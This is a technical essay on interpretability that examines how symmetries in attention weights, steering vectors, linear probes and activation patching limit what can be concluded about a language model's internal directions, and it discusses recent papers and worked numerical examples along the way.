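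The singular value decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ pairs query-side directions with key-side directions and gives the strength of each pair. The decomposition doesn't depend on $A$, but a large singular value matters only if real inputs vary along those directions. The fourth row of the table is true because multiplying $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix doesn't change which input directions it maps to zero, so those directions can be found from $W_Q$ alone.

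Comparing two separately trained models requires more care, because their residual streams may also differ by a rotation, which changes the singular directions but not the singular values.

Morrow shows how much the size of $W_Q$ depends on the training method. Gradient flow conserves $W_QW_Q^\top-W_KW_K^\top$, just as it conserved the corresponding difference in the recommenders. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, plain gradient descent kept this quantity almost constant. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, changed it substantially, making the query matrix larger in some heads and the key matrix larger in others. Morrow then rebalanced the two matrices every 200 steps without changing their product, and the overall loss was the same. This rebalancing uses singular vectors, so it isn't suitable for a model with RoPE, which would require rebalancing each pair of coordinates separately.

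The arbitrary scale can also distort rankings of heads. Kim rescaled the query and key matrices of text classifiers and ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. Across 66 tests, the two rankings shared a median of one of their top three heads. In the largest of 14 pruning tests, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning, but their rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

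### Checking the algebra on real models

Wang and Wang applied permitted transformations to GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The outputs stayed the same to machine precision, while other transformations caused large errors. We would expect those errors if the list of permitted transformations is complete, but only the proof can rule out transformations that nobody has tried.

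If the loss depends only on the product of the query and key matrices, their training gradients $G_Q$ and $G_K$ must satisfy $W_QG_Q^\top=G_KW_K^\top$ in the notation used here. SS (2026) tested this identity in *Your Query Is My Key*, and the two sides agreed to within about $10^{-14}$.

Both matrices are necessary. SS explains that using the same matrix for queries and keys makes the scores symmetric, so "it" would have the same score with "cat" as "cat" has with "it". In a model with 4,096 coordinates and heads of width 128, the two matrices have 1,048,576 weights. The free transformations account for 16,384 of them, but sharing one matrix would remove 524,288.

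### Merging after alignment

Tran and colleagues compared separately trained models using the weight transformations that leave a head's function unchanged. They paired the heads of two models by comparing their query-key and value-output products, without first aligning the heads internally. For each pair, they then found which of these transformations brings the weights closest together. With RoPE, this reduces to a one-variable search for each pair of coordinates.

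The experiments tested this on six-layer image and text classifiers that differed only in a retrained first attention layer. They measured how much the loss rises when the two models' weights are mixed. Pairing the heads without aligning them internally left 62–91% of the rise that occurs with no alignment. Adding a rotation inside each head reduced this to 10–16%, and the full method reduced it to 7–12%. Most of the apparent distance between these layers therefore came from the hidden matrices.

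When Tran and colleagues retrained entire models, their method worked only on small data sets. It failed on ImageNet and several large text collections, and they suggest that the loss landscape of large models is too complex. Inadequate alignment seems a more likely explanation, because Li and Shen succeeded with billion-parameter models using a method that also rotates the residual stream and adjusts the transformations by gradient descent. Tran and colleagues note that nobody can certify that an alignment is the best one.

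*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) aligns models whose attention heads share keys before transferring skills from one model to another. It fits one rotation for each group of heads. In a model with RoPE, an unrestricted rotation would change the attention scores, so the fit would have to rotate each pair of dimensions separately.

Another approach, in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026), avoids alignment inside the heads by merging the product matrices themselves and then splitting the result into two factors. The average of two products of rank 128 usually has rank 256, so a head of width 128 can only approximate it.

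### Heads that use only part of their width

The proofs of completeness assume that the matrices have full rank, but a head may need fewer dimensions than it has. Varadarajan and colleagues study this case theoretically, using a head that learns to imitate another head whose query-key product has a rank $r$ smaller than $d$.

Some equivalent versions of such a head cannot be converted into one another by an invertible matrix. For example, an unused coordinate can have large query weights as long as its key weights are zero. That coordinate of the query would then be large for many tokens but would never affect a score.

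Effective parameters are also harder to count when the rank is lower. Varadarajan and colleagues use the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how fast the set of nearly perfect parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. For an identifiable model, it is half the number of parameters. With full rank, subtracting $d^2$ from the number of weights and halving the result gives the right coefficient. With lower rank, this formula is wrong, because at a solution where the unused weights are all zero, mixing the unused coordinates doesn't change the weights. Only $r(2d-r)$ of the $d^2$ mixing directions then change them.

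Take inputs with four coordinates, a head of width 2 and a product of rank 1. The two matrices have 16 weights.

| Method of counting | Effective parameters |
|---|---|
| All weights | 16 |
| Subtract $d^2=4$ | 12 |
| Count the nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix | 7 |
| Twice the exact learning coefficient | 10 |

Three directions are completely free, and seven change the product at first order. The other six correspond to unused weights, which affect the product only when query and key weights change together, like $ab$ near $a=b=0$. In this example, these six count as three, but the local test introduced at the start would have treated them all as free.

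The exact formula holds only where the unused weights are zero, and Varadarajan and colleagues haven't yet tested it on trained heads. In practice, a head's surplus singular values are more likely to be small than exactly zero.

### The same scores in different roles

Suppose that a head gives "it" the highest score with "cat" in every equivalent version of the model. The head could be matching pronouns to what they refer to, but it could also be favouring the most recent animal or the subject of the sentence. All three explanations predict the same scores on this sentence, so distinguishing them requires sentences on which their predictions differ.

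The scores also don't determine what happens to the information. Two heads can have identical scores and opposite value-output products, so that one adds a vector to the residual stream and the other subtracts it. Later layers may respond to that vector or ignore it. More generally, Rosario Freytes (2026) argues in *Architecture Before the Formula* that an operation's role depends on the computations that produce its input and use its output, as well as on the function it computes.

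An intervention gives more direct evidence. A researcher can replace the head's output with its average and check whether the model still handles pronouns correctly. If it does, the head isn't necessary for that task, but it may still contribute to it, since other heads may take over when its output is replaced.

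## Steering vectors and probes: many directions with the same effect

Researchers can also intervene on a model without choosing a head or a neuron. In *steering*, they pick a layer and add a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text:

$$h\to h+\alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ is the *steering vector* and the number $\alpha$ is its strength. A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual version of the same message, and average the differences between their activations. If steering works, adding $v$ makes the text more formal.

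*Probing* reads activations instead of changing them. A linear probe computes $w\cdot h+b$ from an activation vector $h$ and classifies the text as formal, for example, if the result is positive. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples without changing the model.

Only the product $\alpha v$ enters the model, so a vector of length 5 at strength 2 has the same effect as a unit vector in that direction at strength 10. Any product of two scalar factors has this freedom of scale. A strength therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the length of $v$, preferably relative to the typical length of the activations at that layer, because the overall size of the residual stream is arbitrary too. Similarly, multiplying a probe's $w$ and $b$ by the same positive constant doesn't change any of its classifications.

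### Components that later layers ignore

Two steering vectors are equivalent if they produce the same output for every prompt and every steering strength. They can point in different directions, because part of a vector may have no effect on later layers.

The *Jacobian* $J$ is a table of slopes that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the activations, with a row for each output and a column for each activation coordinate. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activations, which changes the outputs by $\alpha Jv$ to first order. If $Jn=0$ for some vector $n$, then $J(v+n)=Jv$, so adding $n$ to $v$ doesn't change this first-order effect. All such vectors form the *null space* of $J$.

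Suppose a model has three activation coordinates and two outputs, the scores of the words "Dear" and "Sincerely", with

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad n=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Jn=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows four steering vectors that differ by multiples of $n$.

| Steering vector | Change in the two scores | Length | Cosine with the first vector |
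|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| (3, 2, −1) | 2, 1 | 3.74 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2, 1 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| (−1, −2, 3) | 2, 1 | 3.74 | −0.48 |

The last vector points partly away from the first but has the same effect. Scaling all four to length 1 would not make them equal. We can pick one by taking the shortest, $(1,0,1)$, which has no component along $n$. But that choice is a convention, and the model may well represent formality along one of the others.

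### When the equivalence is only approximate

The calculation above replaces the later layers with their slopes at one point. Suppose all activations start at zero and the score of "Dear" is $h_1+h_3+0.1h_3^2$. The slopes at zero are the same as before, but the vectors no longer have the same effect at high strength.

| Strength | "Dear" score with (2, 1, 0) | "Dear" score with (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
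| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |

Someone who raises the strength until the text visibly changes may already have left the range in which the two vectors are interchangeable.

The Jacobian also differs between prompts. If a second prompt changes its first row to $(1,0,2)$, the vector $(2,1,0)$ still changes the scores by 2 and 1, but $(1,0,1)$ changes them by 3 and 1. The second prompt's null space consists of multiples of $(2,1,-1)$, so only the zero vector lies in both null spaces, and the effects on the two prompts together determine $v$. More prompts don't help if their Jacobians all have the same null space.

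Some components of a steering vector have no effect at any strength on any prompt. In GPT-2, for example, every layer and the final readout first apply LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates. Adding the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream therefore never changes the output. This is a true gauge freedom, but only in one direction.

It is less clear how many other directions have the same effect. The small example must have a null space because it has fewer outputs than coordinates. A language model may have about 4,000 coordinates and 50,000 output scores, so the shape of its Jacobian doesn't guarantee a null space. More likely, it has many directions whose effects are too small for a given test to detect.

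### Tests with perpendicular and retrained vectors

In February 2026, researchers tested whether different steering vectors can have the same effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of prompts per trait, then made altered versions by adding random vectors perpendicular to the originals. With each version, they generated ten texts for each of 100 new prompts and scored how strongly the texts showed the trait, from 0 to 1. Across ten random vectors per trait, the scores for the original and altered versions differed by an average of 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, which is negligible. For formality, the scores also stayed close at steering strengths from 0 to 2. The researchers concluded that steering vectors are not identifiable.

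The scores don't support that conclusion well. When the researchers steered with a perpendicular vector alone, the texts scored 96% to 101% as high as with the original vector. A vector in the null space would have no effect on its own, so texts steered with it should score about the same as unsteered texts. Most likely, the original vectors had little effect on the scores either. The formality scores appear to have been around 0.9, which left little room for steering to raise them. Comparing each score with that of unsteered text would show whether the original vectors had an effect.

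The perturbations may also have been small, because the researchers chose them so that the altered vector had about the same length as the original. By Pythagoras, adding a perpendicular vector 30% as long as $v$ increases the length by only 4%, while adding one as long as $v$ increases it by 41%. The two versions also did not behave alike on individual prompts. The researchers expected the two versions' scores to be highly correlated, but the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Comparing next-word probabilities directly would avoid the randomness of generated text and give a much stricter test.

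*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives better evidence that different directions can steer the same behaviour. Braun made steering vectors from seven types of prompt and tested them on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This doesn't show that the vectors are equivalent, because vectors with similar average effects can affect individual questions differently. The vectors may also share a component that produces most of their effect.

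Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions, and when $v$ clearly separated examples with and without the behaviour. Braun argues that steering sometimes fails because a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, in which case there is no correct steering vector to recover.

### Conditions for a unique direction

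The researchers who tested the random perturbations also proposed four ways to recover a unique direction but have not yet compared them in experiments.

Independent component analysis can find each trait's direction, up to order and scale, if traits vary independently, at most one has a Gaussian distribution, and activations are a linear mixture of them. Some traits, such as formality and politeness, probably don't vary independently. The method also finds how activations move when a trait changes, not which vectors have the same effect on the output. Adding a component that later layers ignore to the direction it finds would give a different vector with the same effect.

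Another way to identify $v$ is to assume that it has few nonzero coordinates and measure its effects on sufficiently varied prompts. But rotating the residual stream turns a sparse vector into a dense one, so this works only if the model's coordinates are meaningful.

The researchers also suggest comparing several kinds of prompts or versions of a model, and keeping whatever predicts the output the same way in all of them. They concede that this determines the underlying traits only up to an invertible transformation.

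Their last suggestion is to require steering vectors at successive layers to match. They argue that a component that has no effect at one layer will generally have one at the next, but the chain rule contradicts this. If $M$ is the Jacobian of the layer in between, then $J_{\ell}=J_{\ell+1}M$. So if $J_\ell n=0$, then $J_{\ell+1}(Mn)=0$, and the component $Mn$ that $n$ produces at the next layer has no first-order effect either.

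### What equal behaviour says about the final layer

Probes raise the question of which properties of the activations would be the same in another model with the same behaviour. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, answer it for the final layer, where a readout matrix $\Lambda$ converts the hidden vector $\gamma(x)$ of a text $x$ into a score for every possible next word. Suppose that two models with $d$ coordinates give the same scores, that the first model's hidden vectors span all $d$ dimensions, and that both readout matrices have rank $d$. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix $A$ with

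$$\gamma_*(x)=A^{-\top}\gamma(x),\qquad \Lambda_*=\Lambda A^\top.$$

This is the result for paired encoders, with next words in place of captions. If the models' probabilities are equal but their scores may differ, the second model's readout vectors may also all be shifted by the same vector, because this adds the same amount to every score. The result then requires the differences between readout vectors to span all $d$ dimensions. If the readout has a bias, the hidden vectors may also be shifted by a constant, which makes the relation *affine*, a linear map plus a shift. *All or None* (2024) extends the analysis to models of different widths and shows that nonlinear distortions are possible when the vectors don't span the whole space.

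Real models' scores agree only approximately. Lee and Kondor prove that if the two score vectors differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (root mean square), then the hidden vectors differ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma_0$ after the best linear alignment, where $\sigma_0$ is the smallest singular value of the second readout matrix. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma_0=0.5$, this bound is 0.2.

This is consistent with the classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues, which had nearly equal probabilities but very different vectors, because nearly equal probabilities don't imply nearly equal scores. For example, lowering a word's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly changes the other words' probabilities, but it lowers the word's score by 6.9 relative to theirs. Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that compares log-probabilities, and prove that models close by this measure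 have similar vectors, up to a linear map.

### What this asks of a probe

Lee and Kondor conclude that every probe on one model should have a counterpart that gives the same scores on an equivalent model. For a linear probe $w$, the counterpart is $Aw$ if the equivalent model's hidden vectors are the original ones multiplied by $A^{-\top}$. A steering vector $v$ becomes $A^{-\top}v$, so the angle between the probe and the steering vector depends on the arbitrary choice of $A$. Their inner product $w\cdot v$ stays the same, like the scores of paired encoders. Adding $\alpha v$ to a hidden vector therefore changes the probe's score by $\alpha\, w\cdot v$ in both models.

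A probe that reads only a few coordinates may have no counterpart that also reads only a few, because $A$ can spread those coordinates over all the others. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of continuous probes has a limited number of adjustable coefficients, includes all sums and multiples of its members, and is closed under affine maps, then it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the case of degree one.

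A simulation with 64 coordinates applied 20 random affine maps to the activations. Quadratic probes converted algebraically to the new coordinates gave the same scores to within about $10^{-11}$. A probe restricted to the same 50 terms in the new coordinates failed, with an average $R^2$ of −18.3.

A probe's polynomial degree matters when the property it detects depends on a product. For example, whether a subject and verb agree depends on whether both are singular or both plural. Lee and Kondor trained small probes on the subject and the verb separately, then combined their scores. On three models, a linear combination ranked an agreeing pair above a disagreeing one 73% to 76% of the time. Adding products of the scores raised this to between 90% and 96%.

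Training a probe from a stable family can still give unstable results, because training often penalises large probe weights. The penalty depends on scale, as it does for the connection weights in the wiring-diagram models, so training on the same data in different coordinates can produce probes that classify some texts differently.

Lee and Kondor also use these ideas to move probes between models. They remove the directions that don't affect any probe in a collection, then use unlabelled texts to fit a map between the remaining directions in the two models. Probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct then worked on Mistral-7B without any labels from Mistral. The chance that a probe ranked an example of its concept above a non-example was 67% for jailbreak attempts and 97% for positive sentiment. The theorem doesn't explain this success, since the two models don't behave identically.

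Probes from outside the collection transferred better through a map between the full activations. The privacy-violation probe scored 93% on Mistral with this map and 68% with the reduced one. Lee and Kondor regard the lower score as a useful warning that the collection doesn't cover privacy. They count 5 of 21 probes as "silent failures" of the full map, but these probes scored at least 75% on all three target models and lacked only advance evidence that they would work.

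### Symmetry or causal evidence

Lee and Kondor's requirement is one version of the broader view that symmetries should determine what counts as a good explanation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) illustrates a symmetry with $f(z)=|z|$. This function has the same output for $z$ and $-z$, so an explanation of it shouldn't depend on the sign of $z$.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes four symmetries, which go well beyond changes of coordinates. They require that a user can predict the model's outputs, that the model keeps only the information the task requires, that its concepts mean the same as the user's, and that it has a form the user can reason about, such as a linear one. Barbiero and colleagues argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too informal to test and that one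 based on these symmetries could replace them.

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) agree that an explanation shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of representation, but they object that the symmetry framework doesn't specify how violating a symmetry makes an existing method fail. They also worry that favouring symmetries that suit human users could lead researchers to overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but doesn't fit human concepts.

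Their alternative is to state exactly which quantity a claim is about, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. They sort claims into three levels:

| Level | Question about refusals | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | A probe |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Steering |
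| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular request? | An intervention plus a model of what stays fixed |

Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a higher level than the evidence supported.

The objection about failures is weaker for coordinate changes than for the four broader symmetries, because the probe with 50 fixed terms fails as a direct result of violating coordinate symmetry. But a probe can satisfy the symmetry requirement and still read a property that the model never uses, which only an intervention can reveal. We still need invariance when we have causal evidence, because the steering vectors in the first table all have the same causal effect to first order.

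How much freedom is acceptable depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier can tolerate any affine map, and that steering may require only the right group of directions. Editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates.

### What a working steering vector shows

If adding $v$ makes a model refuse more often, then $v$ can control refusal at that layer and on the kinds of prompt tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that $v$ is the model's own variable for refusal. The vector may combine several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the model may not use this direction without steering.

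*Activation patching* copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. Some experiments copy only the component along a chosen direction $d$, which then determines both what the patch reads from one run and what it writes into the other. A part of $d$ that is harmless in a steering vector can therefore be misleading in patching.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how copying part of an activation from one text to another can change the output even when copying all of it does not. Suppose the first coordinate differs between two texts but later layers ignore it, while the second affects the output but is zero for both texts. The activations are $(0,0)$ for the first text and $(4,0)$ for the second. Replacing the first activation with the second has no effect on the output. Copying only the component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives $(2,2)$, whose nonzero second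 coordinate changes the output.

A part of an activation vector can also have a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole vector. If one part changes a score by 6 and the rest by −2, the whole changes it by 4. The first part has a larger effect than the whole only because the experiment left out the part that opposes it, so the larger effect doesn't make it purer evidence of the concept.

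For a single state change $\Delta$ and a gradient at an angle $\theta$ to it, with $\theta$ below 90°, the best direction lies halfway between the two and has

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole. At 60° this is 1.5, and at 78.5° it is 3. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change Qwen2.5-0.5B's verdict on film reviews from "great" to "terrible" or back, it had 3.0 times the effect of copying the whole final state. In six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

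The usual training loss rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Averaging activation differences, as in the steering method described above, doesn't reward large effects. But researchers who try many layers and vectors and keep the one with the strongest effect reintroduce some of this bias. We would have better evidence that a model uses a direction if its activations on ordinary texts with and without the concept differed along that direction, and if removing this difference weakened the behaviour but left others intact.
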